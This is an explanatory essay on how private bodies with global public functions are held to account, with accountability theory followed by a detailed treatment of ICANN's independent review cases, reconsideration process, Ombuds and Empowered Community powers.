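# Accountability of private bodies that perform global public functions: ICANN, Wikipedia, standard-setters and the overseers of AI developers

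## What is a private body with a global public function, and who can call it to account?

A private body with a global public function is an organisation that no government owns but whose decisions people all over the world have to live with. ICANN coordinates the names and numbers by which computers find each other on the internet. The Wikimedia Foundation runs Wikipedia. Other nonprofits write the technical standards that let networks work together and the accounting standards that companies follow in their annual reports. The public elected none of their leaders, and nobody can buy a controlling share in a nonprofit. Such a body's insiders are the directors, trustees, executives and senior staff who control its decisions. Over the past three decades, founders, users and critics have devised various accountability devices, which are rules or procedures that let others question, judge or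 remove insiders, or reverse their decisions. The same problem now arises in artificial intelligence, where a nonprofit foundation oversees OpenAI and a trust elects most of Anthropic's board.

### The bodies

ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is a California nonprofit public-benefit corporation that coordinates the top level of the Domain Name System, the directory that turns a name typed into a browser into the numerical address of a machine. Its mission under the *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) is to coordinate the names in the root zone (the master list of endings such as .org and .uk), policy on registering names under the generic endings, and the allocation of internet addresses at the highest level. In the same bylaws, ICANN disclaims any regulatory authority from government, though in practice it hardly needs any.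 The internet governance scholar Milton Mueller pointed out in *ICANN, Inc.* (Mueller, 2009) that the board governs through private contracts with the businesses that run the generic endings and sell names under them, and that those businesses cannot exist without a contract. The contract terms also affect domain name owners, who have no vote for ICANN's directors.

The Wikimedia Foundation is a US charity that owns Wikipedia's servers and trademarks and employs about 650 people. Some 277,000 volunteers across its projects do most of the writing and editing. Wikipedia carries no advertising and relies on donations. It also reaches people who never visit it. Pew Research Center (2026) notes that it is among the top sources in Google's search results and that AI developers train language models on it. In its tax return for the year to June 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) reported net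 assets of $296.6 million, about $25 million more than a year earlier. Its offices are in San Francisco, but it is a Florida corporation. According to its handbook for trustees, it therefore falls under Florida's corporation law and attorney general, as well as the US tax authority. Readers and donors have no vote, and the volunteers are legally neither its employees nor its members.

Among standard-setters, the IFRS Foundation perhaps has the most power over outsiders. By its own count, companies in more than 140 jurisdictions must use its accounting standards. It works from London, but under its constitution (2021) it is a Delaware not-for-profit corporation, governed by trustees, with a Monitoring Board of public authorities to oversee them and two expert boards to write the standards. The 22 trustees appoint their own successors, according to IAS Plus' *IFRS Foundation Trustees*, a reference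 page from the accounting firm Deloitte. Lenders and pension savers who rely on a company's accounts have no say in the choice. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the protocols computers use to exchange data, is more loosely organized. Anyone may take part in its work, and its legal entity is a company whose only member is the Internet Society, a nonprofit.

### Why the usual controls are missing

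Mueller distinguishes four ways to hold an organisation to account. People can vote for its leaders or remove them, which is direct accountability. They can take their custom or support elsewhere, which is exit. An outside authority such as a court or regulator can reverse its decisions or punish it. Or people can speak up, which Mueller calls voice and considers the weakest of the four, because a board can listen and change nothing. An ordinary company faces strong forms of the first two and some of the third. In 2009 ICANN showed the opposite pattern. It had no shareholders or members, and the only possible competitor was a rival root for the whole internet. The outside check was weak because the review process was costly and non-binding, but there was a great deal of voice. ICANN's 2016 reforms strengthened the outside check and gave its constituencies new powers over the board, so that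 part of the assessment is out of date.

How easily people can leave also differs from body to body. Exit is a real threat to the IETF, since engineers who dislike a protocol need not adopt it. Wikipedia's editors can also leave, at least in theory, because the free licence lets anyone copy the articles and start again elsewhere (a fork). In a country that has written the IFRS standards into law, companies do not have that choice, and only the government can leave.

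In California's nonprofit law, a "member" is a person with legal rights. *ICANN's articles without members* (BTW Media) explains that attending meetings or commenting on proposals does not give anyone a member's rights to vote, inspect records or sue. The law lets a public-benefit corporation have no members, and ICANN has none. ICANN's *Bylaws* (2000) already ruled out members in the same year that ICANN let internet users around the world vote for some of its directors.

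Under US law, the directors of a nonprofit owe care and loyalty to the corporation and must use its assets for its stated purposes. They have no duty to give users a result they like. ICANN's bylaws commit it to act for the benefit of the internet community as a whole, which sets a standard for its conduct but does not entitle every user to enforce it. Enforcement requires standing, the right to bring a particular complaint, which courts and panels usually limit to those a decision has directly harmed. For everyone else, the state attorney general, who supervises charities, can sue the directors on the public's behalf. A single US state may therefore be the only public authority with a general power to ensure that an organisation serving the world keeps to its purposes.

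A treaty body could in principle take over these functions, as one has in civil aviation, but this is rare in the fields covered here. According to *Accountability challenges confronting cyberspace governance*, the activities of ICANN and the IETF do not rest on international legal instruments. Mueller's explanation is that outside control of a worldwide body must come either from one government, whose laws have no legitimacy abroad, or from a treaty, which is slow to negotiate and draws in other disputes. Governments have also chosen against treaty bodies. When the United States prepared to give up its supervision of ICANN, it said it would not accept a replacement led by governments or an intergovernmental organisation, according to a transition document on ICANN's community site.

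### What it means to be accountable

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An observer can check whether these elements are present, whereas in looser use the word can cover almost any good quality in an institution. An arrangement that lacks any of them is something weaker than accountability. An organisation that publishes all its documents is transparent, but there may be no forum scrutinising it. One that consults widely before it decides is open to participation, which Bovens treats as an input to policy, because accountability in his sense concerns what the actor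 has already done.

Under this narrow definition, much of what private bodies offer as accountability does not count. ICANN must give at least 21 days' public notice before its board adopts a policy that substantially affects the internet or third parties, must take comments, and must publish its reasons afterwards. Without these duties a forum would have little to work with, but on their own they carry no consequence for a board that reads the comments and ignores them. Mueller goes further and argues that participation can displace accountability. The main example is ICANN's decision in 2002 to replace the direct election of directors by users with a fifteen-person advisory committee. Without alleging a plot, Mueller argues that a board with no other source of legitimacy will naturally invite more people to talk.

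Bovens writes "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because an ombudsman often has no power to punish and still gets results, by exposing a fault that parliament then acts on. The consequence may be a fine, a lost career or a veto. It need not come from the forum itself, and it is enough that it could happen. Lindberg, another scholar of accountability, argues that the talk of actors and forums is a reinvention that blurs the line between accountability and other limits on power, and that it wrongly reduces "sanction" to punishment. Lindberg counted well over 100 subtypes and usages of "accountability" in the literature.

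The complaint about blurring has some force, as the veto shows. Bovens lists a forum's power to block a decision among the possible consequences. The political theorist Ruth Grant and the international relations scholar Robert Keohane do not, because in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005) they treat accountability as always operating after the fact. On their view, a president's veto is a check or balance, while impeachment is accountability. But several of the most important powers over private bodies, including ICANN, are vetoes. Excluding them on a point of classification would make no sense for anyone who wants to know what restrains insiders, and the term "accountability device" includes them.

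Grant and Keohane's larger contribution is to distinguish two views of who is entitled to judge the powerful. Under delegation, the powerful answer to those who entrusted them with power. Under participation, they answer to those affected by their decisions. In a democracy the two groups largely coincide, because voters both choose the government and live under its laws, so an election satisfies both views. Across borders the two groups differ. The World Bank meets the delegation standard by answering to the governments that created and fund it, but its critics apply the participation standard and call it unaccountable because it does not answer to the poor people its projects affect. Giving everyone affected a say would not settle the matter because, as Grant and Keohane observe, anyone who buys petrol could then claim a part in the deliberations of OPEC, the oil producers' cartel. There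 is no world public with settled boundaries and a habit of acting together.

They therefore looked for mechanisms that work without one and found seven. The last column below applies each of them to private bodies.

| Mechanism | Who does the judging | What the powerful may lose | Example among private bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors inside the organisation | Career prospects | A chief executive over staff; it stops below the board |
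| Supervisory | States, over the organisations they direct | Freedom to act, or office | The Monitoring Board above the IFRS trustees |
| Fiscal | Funders | Budget | A large donor to a charity |
| Legal | Courts | Anything from some authority to their liberty | A suit by a state attorney general |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Capital or custom | Users who move to a rival |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Cooperation and support | Another standards body that stops working with them |
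| Public reputation | Peers and the wider public | Prestige and self-esteem | Bad press, or a protest by volunteers |

Grant and Keohane attach the first four mainly to delegation and the others to participation. The first four are weak checks on nonprofits, because activists or engineers typically founded these organisations on their own initiative, so no outside body gave them their powers or has the job of taking them back. The remaining checks are mostly reputation, peers and money, which constrain weak organisations most. A small charity that makes a false claim may lose its donors, but a large one with a secure name can survive it easily, so the constraint weakens as the organisation becomes more important. ICANN is a partial exception, since the US government helped create it and supervised it until 2016.

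This is an argument from structure, and one piece of evidence that Grant and Keohane cite fits poorly with it. In 2003 the One World Trust, a British research charity, rated seven nonprofits, six firms and five intergovernmental organisations on features such as member control, complaint procedures and access to information, and found no significant difference between the three types. Eighteen organisations are too few to prove much. The ratings also covered matters such as whether a complaint procedure exists, which is weak evidence of whether complaints change anything.

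Adding more accountability devices may not help. In *Pathologies of Accountability*, the political scientist Jonathan Koppell (2005) separates five things that people mean by accountability: transparency (did it disclose the facts?), liability (did anyone face consequences for a failure?), controllability (did it do what its principal wanted?), responsibility (did it follow the rules?) and responsiveness (did it meet the needs of the people it serves?). He argues that these can conflict, as when a board breaks its charter to do what its users demand. Koppell calls the resulting condition "multiple accountabilities disorder" and traces it in ICANN's first four years, when its leaders faced incompatible expectations and were criticised whichever they met. Bovens describes a milder version, the problem of many eyes, in which several forums judge the same conduct by different criteria. A complaint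 that a body is unaccountable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which meaning is at stake, and insiders who answer to everyone may be able to play one judge off against another.

### The devices, and how to tell whether they work

The mechanisms for holding private bodies to account fall into six groups. In an independent review, outsiders, usually arbitrators, decide whether insiders broke the organisation's own rules. In an appeal, the complaint goes to another person or committee within the same organisation. A community veto lets a defined group of participants reject a decision, and sometimes remove directors, without proving that anyone broke a rule. Elections let users or contributors choose some of the insiders. Grant and Keohane left elections out of their table because they considered them unworkable on a world scale, but some private bodies have held them. State supervision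 comes from attorneys general, courts, regulators and governments that make their support conditional. Exit means leaving or threatening to leave, including by forking a project.

An accountability device works if it leads insiders to do something they would not otherwise have done, and if the change lasts. The first condition is hard to judge because nobody can directly observe what would have happened without the device. It is hardest to judge when the device works best, since insiders who expect to lose a challenge may never announce their plan. A fair assessment can credit a device with this kind of deterrence only where there is some trace of it, such as a published proposal that the board withdrew once a challenge looked likely.

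A hypothetical case illustrates the five possible outcomes. Suppose a nonprofit keeps the world's only register of serial numbers for medical implants, and its board votes to triple the fee hospitals pay for each search. Under its bylaws, any hospital harmed by the decision can take it to an outside panel.

- Reversal: the panel cancels the vote and the old fee returns.
- Reopening: the panel finds that the board skipped a required consultation and orders it to decide again. The board may well choose the same fee.
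- Deterrence: several hospitals give notice of a claim, and the board drops the increase before the panel ever sits.
- Exposure: the panel publishes a finding that the chair misled the other directors and makes the register pay the hospitals' legal costs, but the fee stays where it is.
- No effect: a patients' association brings the claim, the panel dismisses it because only hospitals have standing, and the fee goes up.

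The assessment of a case can change over time. If the board loses before the panel, waits eighteen months and passes the same increase with the paperwork in order, the hospitals have been spared a year and a half of higher bills. That helps them, but much less than they could have expected from the panel's ruling. The scale also measures influence rather than whether the outcome was just. When a panel rightly dismisses a foolish complaint, the insiders' position doesn't change, so the case is recorded as having no effect.

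## What happens when someone wins a case against ICANN?

A claimant who wins a case against ICANN usually gets a public ruling that ICANN broke its own rules, a refund of some costs, and a second decision from the same board. ICANN's 2016 reforms made these rulings binding, though the bylaws require less of ICANN than that word suggests. The two best-known winners under the new rules, the domain company Afilias and the registrar Namecheap, both failed to get what they sought in arbitration.

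### How a case runs

The Independent Review Process (IRP) is an arbitration in which three outside panelists decide whether ICANN broke its articles or bylaws. A claim can concern anything that the board, a director, an officer or a staff member did or failed to do. Under ICANN's bylaws, any person, company or group may bring a claim, but only if the alleged breach directly caused it harm. The Empowered Community, the legal body through which ICANN's constituencies act together, does not have to prove harm and can bring a claim at ICANN's expense.

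Nobody can use the IRP to contest who runs a country's domain ending, such as .uk, how internet addresses are shared out, or the code numbers that protocols use. According to BTW Media, decisions on applications to ICANN's grant programme have since been excluded too. Claimants also cannot argue that the terms of a contract in force on 1 October 2016, or of its renewal, go beyond ICANN's mission. Since ICANN governs mainly by contract, this rules out a large share of the complaints people might want to bring, and leaves them to challenge how ICANN reached an agreement.

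Before filing, the claimant normally enters the Cooperative Engagement Process, a private negotiation with ICANN. The process is nominally voluntary, but a claimant that fails to take part in good faith and then loses must pay all of ICANN's reasonable legal fees, which it would not normally owe. Either side can end the talks once it concludes that they are not making progress, or ask for a mediator after one meeting. ICANN publishes the names of those who ask for talks, and its list for 26 July 2021 shows one open request, over .hotel (ICANN, 2021). A working table from ICANN (2016) describes the discussions as confidential and inadmissible in the later case. This makes it hard to judge how well the IRP works. If ICANN gives way during the talks because it expects to lose, outsiders may see only that the complaint ended.

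If the talks fail, the claimant files with the International Centre for Dispute Resolution (ICDR), the arm of the American Arbitration Association that administers the cases. ICDR's *Interim Supplementary Procedures for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN)* (2018) require a claimant to file within 120 days of learning that the act affected it and within twelve months of the act. The opening argument is limited to 25 double-spaced pages, with no limit on the evidence attached. Hearings normally take place by telephone or video and consist of argument only. A party can ask the panel to order the other side to hand over documents, but it cannot question the other side's witnesses under oath before the hearing, which American courts allow.

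The claimant and ICANN each choose one panelist, and those two choose the third. All three are supposed to come from a standing panel of at least seven experts who know the domain name system and serve fixed five-year terms. ICANN did not name the members of that panel until September 2024, eight years after the current version of the bylaws called for it. Until then, the parties chose outside arbitrators. Losing parties also had no appeal, because appeals go to the full standing panel, which can correct a clear error of judgement or the use of a wrong legal standard.

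A claimant can ask a single emergency panelist for interim relief to stop ICANN from carrying out the disputed decision while the case is running. It must show that it faces harm that could not be put right later and that the balance of hardship tips decidedly in its favour. It must also show either that it will probably win or that its case raises serious questions.

The panel considers the merits of the dispute afresh. It makes its own findings of fact, follows earlier panels' rulings on the same provisions, and decides by majority. The one exception is a claim about how directors exercised their fiduciary duties, where the panel may not replace a reasonable business judgement with its own. Under the bylaws, the target is six months from filing to decision, but missing it gives nobody grounds for complaint.

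Under ICANN's bylaws, the panel's decisions are final and binding, and ICANN consents to their enforcement in court. The panel can dismiss a claim, declare whether ICANN broke its articles or bylaws, recommend that ICANN stay a decision, and allocate costs. But it has no express power to cancel a contract, award a domain or rewrite a policy. So ICANN must accept a finding that it broke the rules, but its board decides what to do next. The board must announce, with reasons, whether it will comply, and the claimant can go to court if it refuses.

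ICANN pays the panelists and the administrator. Each side pays its own lawyers, unless the panel finds that the loser's claim or defence was frivolous or abusive.

### Four fights over domain endings

Most of the famous cases began with an application to run a new domain ending. The first to reach a ruling concerned .xxx, which ICM Registry wanted to run for adult websites. The board agreed in 2005 to negotiate a contract but rejected the application in 2007 after governments objected. In February 2010 a panel found, by two votes to one, that the board had not applied its documented policy neutrally and fairly when it changed its mind. The panel also held that its declaration was only advisory, but the board approved a contract in March 2011 and ICM got its domain. This counts as a reversal on the five-outcome scale, and it happened under the weaker, pre-2016 version of the process.

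DotConnectAfrica, which had applied for .africa, did less well. ICANN's board stopped processing its application after the Governmental Advisory Committee, through which governments advise the board, objected. In July 2015 the panel ruled that the board had broken ICANN's own rules, both by what it did and by what it left undone. It recommended holding off on the rival application and letting DotConnectAfrica's evaluation resume, and the board accepted this within days. Murphy (2015), writing on the trade news site Domain Incite, reported that DotConnectAfrica expected to get the domain as a result. The evaluation resumed and the dispute moved to other legal venues, but another applicant won the domain.

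DotConnectAfrica's founder, Sophia Bekele, still cites the case as proof that the process has no real power. In a September 2026 CircleID commentary, *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation*, she complains that when DotConnectAfrica went to court, ICANN argued that it should have filed another IRP instead. She also notes that the process at the time covered only the board's conduct, so DotConnectAfrica could not challenge what staff had done. The 2016 bylaws extended the process to staff conduct. Bekele is an interested party, but nobody disputes that DotConnectAfrica won its case and still did not get the domain.

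The same committee advised against Amazon's applications for .amazon after governments in the Amazon region objected to a company owning the name, and the board turned the applications down. In July 2017 a majority of the panel found that the board had treated the advice as conclusive when it owed the applicant its own independent and objective judgement. The panel did not award Amazon the domain but sent the matter back to the board for reconsideration. The board spent the next two years trying to broker a deal between the company and the governments. When none was reached, it let the applications proceed in 2019, and the domain went live in 2020.

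The dispute over .web lasted the longest and involved the most money. In 2016 a small company, Nu Dot Co, won an ICANN auction for the ending with a bid of $135 million. The money came from Verisign, which runs .com and had not applied for .web itself. The two companies had signed a Domain Acquisition Agreement in August 2015. Afilias, the runner-up, argued that this arrangement broke the rules of ICANN's programme for new endings, and it began an IRP in November 2018.

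The panel ruled on 20 May 2021. According to ICANN (2021), it found that ICANN had acted inconsistently with two provisions of its bylaws, made some non-binding recommendations, and held that the board, not the panel, should decide who would run .web. Altanovo, the renamed successor of the Afilias company that had brought and won the claim, stressed in its press release that the panel had found that ICANN failed to apply documented policies objectively and fairly, and that the board's next decision would be open to review. Both accounts are accurate but incomplete.

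The board later summarised the ruling as largely faulting ICANN for a failure to decide. In its account, staff had moved towards signing a contract with Nu Dot Co in June 2018 without first settling whether the deal with Verisign was allowed, and the board had neither stopped them nor settled the question itself. Altanovo's lawyer, Ali (2022), wrote to two directors that this was not what the panel had stated. The dispute over the paraphrase is small, but it shows a weakness in sending a case back to the body that lost it, since that body then also interprets the ruling.

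After almost two years, the board resolved on 30 April 2023 that Nu Dot Co's application should go ahead. Verisign welcomed the conclusion that its part in the auction had been appropriate and within ICANN's policies. Altanovo asked for a new round of talks and then filed a second claim, dated 14 July 2023, arguing that the programme's rules required ICANN to award it the domain (Altanovo, 2023).

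CircleID (2023) carried Verisign's argument that no panel could in good faith fault such a thorough decision, and that Altanovo wanted "delay for delay's sake". ICANN had also paused work on .web during the talks, so just asking for them caused a delay. Some of this is fair, but panels can dismiss frivolous claims at the start, and Altanovo's went to a full hearing on the merits in November 2025.

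No ruling followed. BTW Media reports that ICANN's own status list still showed the case as active on 25 June 2026. On 22 July Verisign (2026) announced that .web had gone live under its operation after the "successful resolution of all previous disputes", on confidential terms. IANA's *Root Operations Audit Report* (2026), the official log of changes to the root zone, dates the change to 23 July. Altanovo therefore withdrew between late June and Verisign's announcement, though the parties may have agreed terms earlier. In Domain Incite's *web could be a huge payday for Verisign*, Murphy infers that Verisign paid Altanovo to withdraw, which is plausible but not confirmed.

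The first .web case reopened ICANN's decision, but ICANN reached the same answer. The second had no effect on the decision. Verisign, however, had to wait ten years after the auction for its domain. If Murphy is right, the most valuable thing Altanovo got from the process was the power to keep a competitor waiting, and Verisign, not ICANN, bore the consequences.

Of the four companies in these cases, ICM and Amazon ended up with their domains, and each was the only applicant. DotConnectAfrica and Afilias each had a rival who stood to lose if the board changed its mind. The rulings do not explain this pattern, and four cases are too few to establish much, but it makes sense. A board that has to decide again can easily approve an application if doing so only annoys some governments, but less easily if a competitor will then file a claim.

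### Namecheap and the price caps

Namecheap's case was different because the company had not applied for anything. It is a registrar, which buys domain names wholesale from the registry that runs each ending and sells them to the public. Until 2019, ICANN's contracts capped wholesale price increases for .org and .info at 10% a year. When the contracts came up for renewal that year, ICANN proposed removing the caps. More than 3,200 people and organisations commented on the .org proposal and 514 on the .info one, according to BTW Media. Most of the .org comments were hostile, but ICANN removed the caps anyway. The removal also prompted an investment firm to try to buy the .org registry, but the attempt failed.

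Namecheap filed in February 2020 and first had to show that it had standing. This was not obvious, since it was not a party to either contract and neither price had yet risen sharply. The panel held that an abstract interest in having ICANN follow its rules was not enough, but it accepted that Namecheap had a concrete commercial interest as a buyer of these domains, and that ten-year contracts without a price cap exposed it to a present risk. Namecheap did not have to prove that a proper procedure would have kept the caps. Requiring this would have made procedural complaints almost impossible to bring, because nobody can know what a board would have decided if it had followed the procedure.

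In December 2022 the panel found for Namecheap, ruling that ICANN had not been open and transparent enough, had let staff settle a policy question that needed a formal board decision, and had not followed a proper process for working out what the global public interest required. The panel did not find that the bylaws required price caps. It recommended that ICANN hire an economist to study the question, have the board decide whether the caps should return and, if so, approach the registries about bringing them back. It also asked ICANN to change its procedures to avoid similar lapses.

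Namecheap sued ICANN in the Superior Court in Los Angeles in January 2024, claiming that ICANN had done little about the panel's recommendations for a year. According to Domain Incite, ICANN replied that it had no obligation to act on a panel's "recommendations" and that Namecheap was trying to turn them into requirements. The judge declined to dismiss the case in October 2024, but by then ICANN was already working on the recommendations. It obtained its economist's report, and in November 2024 the board resolved not to bring the caps back.

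In February 2025 the court held that the panel's findings were valid, which was a win for Namecheap, though by then a mostly symbolic one. In April Namecheap asked the court to order ICANN to approach the two registries about some form of price control. The court refused at the end of July, reasoning that ICANN had considered the recommendations and so there was "nothing for this Court to enforce". Under this ruling, a court will confirm a panel's finding but will treat a recommendation as satisfied once the board has considered it, even if the board then rejects it. The ruling comes from a trial court in one state and binds no other judge, but the text of the bylaws gives little basis for arguing against it.

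Namecheap had also begun a second IRP in 2024 to try to undo the decision on price caps. It ended that case "without prejudice", with each side paying its own costs, in a letter to the ICDR of 26 November 2025 (Petillion and Janssen, 2025, *Namecheap, Inc. v. ICANN*). The panel closed the file on 16 December. Namecheap could in theory try a third time, but the letter commits it to following the normal procedures. The 2018 rules also bar claims filed more than twelve months after the act complained of, so it would probably need a new ICANN decision to challenge.

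By Domain Incite's figures, the nonprofit that runs .org had not raised its price by February 2026. The for-profit company that runs .info had raised its price every year, from $10.84 in 2019 to $19 in January 2025, an increase of 75%. That increase does little to vindicate Namecheap, because customers ended up paying about what they could have paid under the old cap. Six annual increases of exactly 10% would have taken the price to $19.20, although the registry did exceed that limit at least once, with a rise of 11.03%.

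Removing the caps has so far cost buyers almost nothing, but the contracts run for ten years, so part of the risk Namecheap described is still ahead. The nonprofit may have held its price steady because of the public row or the pending case. If so, its price should start to rise now that Namecheap has given up.

Namecheap's first case reopened the question of price caps. Without it, and perhaps without the lawsuit that followed, the board would have had no reason to commission a study or vote on the caps. The second case had no effect. The ruling on standing may matter more in the long run than either outcome, because later panels have to take earlier decisions into account. The ruling could allow claims by companies affected by a contract they did not sign.

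### What a case costs

BTW Media collected the dates, as well as the sums that panels ordered ICANN to pay. The table gives the number of months from filing to the main ruling.

| Case | Filed | Ruled | Months | ICANN's payment to the claimant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DotConnectAfrica (.africa) | October 2013 | July 2015 | 21 | $198,046 | Reopening |
| Amazon (.amazon) | March 2016 | July 2017 | 16 | $163,046 | Reopening, then approval |
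| Afilias (.web) | November 2018 | May 2021 | 30 | $929,458 | Reopening, same result |
| Namecheap (.org, .info) | February 2020 | December 2022 | 34 | $58,750 | Reopening, same result |
| Altanovo (.web) | July 2023 | Withdrawn July 2026 | 36 | Not public | No effect |

None of these cases came close to the six-month target, and those under the new bylaws took longer than the two before them. This may be partly because the stakes rose, and in .web a third party had a strong incentive to fight. In Namecheap's case, the delay also made it harder to ask the registries to give anything back, because they had been operating under the challenged contracts for the nearly three years the case ran.

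The payments cover only a fraction of what a claimant spends. In Namecheap's first case, the panel and the administrator cost a total of $855,731, and ICANN bore nearly all of it under the rules. Each side paid its own legal fees, and Namecheap's are not public. The Afilias figure includes $450,000 in legal fees for the dispute over emergency relief. A panel can make one side pay the other's legal fees only if a claim or defence is frivolous or abusive, so the Afilias panel evidently decided that ICANN's defence in that dispute met that test.

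Every claimant in the table either wanted to run a domain ending or, like Namecheap, sold domain names. BTW Media points out that nobody has counted the people who considered a case and gave up because of the cost, so nobody can tell how affordable the process is. In its bylaws, ICANN promises to look for ways to help nonprofit claimants who could not otherwise take part. Such help may be needed. In 2024 Susan Payne, a representative of ICANN's Intellectual Property Constituency, told the council that makes policy on generic endings that her group had looked for others to join a challenge to the board and that none of them could afford to. That challenge was only a reconsideration request, which is far cheaper than an IRP. Jeff Neuman, a liaison on the same council, said that once an IRP starts, ICANN hands the matter to outside lawyers and years of litigation follow with no progress.

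The board thinks claims are too easy to bring. Becky Burr, a director, complained in the same year that the bylaws as written would let a disappointed bidder for an ordinary ICANN contract file an IRP. She is right about the text, since a contractor that lost a bid could plausibly show direct harm. But there have not been many such claims. In September 2024 Domain Incite counted just over 20 cases in 16 years and described ICANN's record in them as "not great". The well-known cases are a misleading sample because lawyers and journalists remember the ones ICANN lost.

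The standing panel is meant to make the process quicker and cheaper. The community committee that chose it received 99 expressions of interest, and ICANN appointed twelve people, mostly lawyers and law professors with long experience of arbitration. One is African and the others are European or North American. None comes from Asia or Latin America, which is odd for a body with a worldwide remit. We can't tell from the cases in the table whether the panel will save time, because the parties had chosen their arbitrators before ICANN published the names. New procedural rules were also in preparation, and in a draft ICANN (2024) assumes that arbitrators will come from the standing panel except in unusual circumstances. Some in the industry objected that Jones Day, the law firm that defends ICANN in these cases, was to write the legal language of the rules.

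### The cheaper routes

Someone who cannot afford an IRP can ask the board to reconsider. Anyone materially harmed by an act of the board or staff can file a reconsideration request. The requester must show that the act contradicted ICANN's mission or policies, that ICANN overlooked material information, or that it relied on false information. Requesters do not pay an arbitrator and can submit up to 25 pages of argument, but they have only 30 days to file after a board decision is published.

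The request goes first to a committee of the board, which can dismiss it at once if it is frivolous or fails to meet the requirements. Otherwise the Ombuds, an officer who handles complaints of unfair treatment, has 15 days to evaluate it. The committee then makes a recommendation, and the requester can file a ten-page reply. The full board decides within 135 days of the original request and does not have to follow the recommendation. This procedure is much faster than the IRP and has some real safeguards. The committee must answer each of the requester's arguments, and the requester can demand a recording and transcript of the board's discussion.

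Under this procedure, the board decides complaints about itself and, when a complaint is about staff, whether to overrule its own staff. Domain Incite reported in May 2024 that ICANN had dismissed almost all of the dozens of requests filed over the years. The high refusal rate doesn't prove bias, since a free procedure attracts weak complaints. But members of the council also objected to how ICANN handled the requests, saying that its lawyers treated each one as a case to win when they should have been trying to solve the underlying problem.

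The Intellectual Property Constituency made a serious complaint in a reconsideration request filed in November 2023. ICANN had decided that nobody should be able to use its accountability procedures to challenge grants from its $220 million fund, and few people disagreed. But the board first tried to achieve this through the terms that applicants had to accept, and then proposed a bylaw amendment that would have let it exempt other programmes later as well. The constituency asked the board to reverse course. The committee dismissed the request without considering its substance, because it found that the constituency had not shown how the board's actions had harmed it and was speculating about the future. That was a defensible reading of the rule on harm, which is similar to the IRP's. It also prevented the constituency from using the procedure to argue that the board was weakening everyone's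 right to complain. The request had no effect, although the board dropped the wider amendment a few months later because the Empowered Community looked certain to reject it.

The Ombuds is the most accessible of the three and the least powerful. The office can investigate, mediate and recommend, but it cannot overturn a decision. ICANN Ombuds Office's *FY 2025 Year in Review* (2026) counts 36 cases within its remit, about 50% more than the year before. About a quarter concerned unfair process, and nearly as many concerned rude language or behaviour. More than half arose at ICANN's own meetings, and 78% of the work consisted of inquiries or collaborative problem-solving. So the typical user is a participant in ICANN's community who is in a dispute with a working group, rather than a registrar or domain owner with a grievance about policy.

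Bovens points out that an ombudsman can get results without any power to punish, but this depends on someone else, such as a parliament, acting on its findings. For ICANN's Ombuds, that is usually the board. The office used its annual review to make a broader criticism, that barriers to sharing power were undermining trust in how ICANN makes decisions. In June 2026 the board's papers included a new framework to replace the office's 2009 one. The Ombuds asked the directors to approve it and to plan a review about two years after its publication (draft resolution in ICANN, 2026).

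## Can ICANN's community overrule its board?

ICANN's community can formally overrule the board, and on a short list of subjects the board has to accept the result. The community has never overturned a board decision. In 2024 the board dropped a change to the bylaws because it faced losing a vote. The only two formal challenges, in 2025 and 2026, ended early because nobody joined the committee that brought them.

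### What replaced the American contract

ICANN did its most sensitive work under a contract with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, until the contract lapsed on 30 September 2016. The contract covered the IANA functions, which are maintaining the root zone and the central records of internet addresses and protocol numbers. It was a crude check on ICANN, because the department could in principle give the work to someone else when the contract came up for renewal.

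A working group from ICANN's own constituencies had designed a replacement. The group's proposals went to the board and then to the NTIA, which approved them, and ICANN amended its bylaws to match, according to *CCWG-Accountability WS2*, a July 2016 blog post on Legally India.

ICANN had no members, so the group had to give somebody a clear legal right to hold the board to the new rules. California law let it create either a member or a designator, who can choose and remove directors but has none of a member's other rights. According to BTW Media, the group chose a designator because it did not want to turn ICANN into a mass-membership corporation, expose participants to uncertain legal duties, or pretend that the world's internet users could be listed on a corporate register.

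This choice gave the community narrower powers, because a member can use its general rights for almost any grievance, while a designator has only the powers written down for it. The bylaws fill part of the gap with extra rights. For example, three constituencies acting together can trigger an independent investigation of a credible allegation of fraud or gross mismanagement.

The result was the Empowered Community, a California nonprofit association that owns no property and employs no staff. It has five associates, which the bylaws call Decisional Participants:

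- the Address Supporting Organization (ASO), for the regional registries that hand out internet addresses;
- the Country Code Names Supporting Organization (ccNSO), for the managers of endings such as .uk;
- the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), for the businesses and noncommercial groups concerned with endings such as .com;
- the At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), for individual internet users;
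- the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), for governments.

Each participant has one vote, regardless of how many people it represents. Five representatives, one from each participant, pass on notices and count the votes, and each must follow their own participant's instructions.

### What the community can do

The Empowered Community formally appoints every director except the president, but it only passes on names that other bodies pick. Its real powers are to block some board decisions, remove directors and sue. The table shows the votes usually needed for each.

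| Power | Participants in favour | Objections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reject an annual budget, operating plan or strategic plan | 4 | 1 |
| Reject a standard bylaw amendment | 3 | 1 |
| Approve an amendment to a fundamental bylaw or to the articles | 3 | 1 |
| Approve a sale of substantially all ICANN's assets | 4 | 1 |
| File a community reconsideration request or IRP claim | 3 | 1 |
| Recall the whole board except the president | 4 | 1 |

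Fundamental bylaws are a protected set that includes the rules on the IRP. The community can also reject certain decisions about the IANA functions.

The procedure for removing a single director depends on who chose that director. A participant can remove a director it chose by a three-quarters majority under its own rules, after inviting the director and the board's chair to talk and holding a public forum. If the vote fails, nobody can normally try again during that director's term. Only a vote across the participants can remove a director chosen by ICANN's Nominating Committee.

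If the board bases a decision on consensus advice from the GAC, which represents governments, the GAC cannot vote on a challenge to that decision. Otherwise governments could advise the board to do something and then help to protect it from challenge. Where a challenge would normally need four votes, ICANN's bylaws require only three in these cases.

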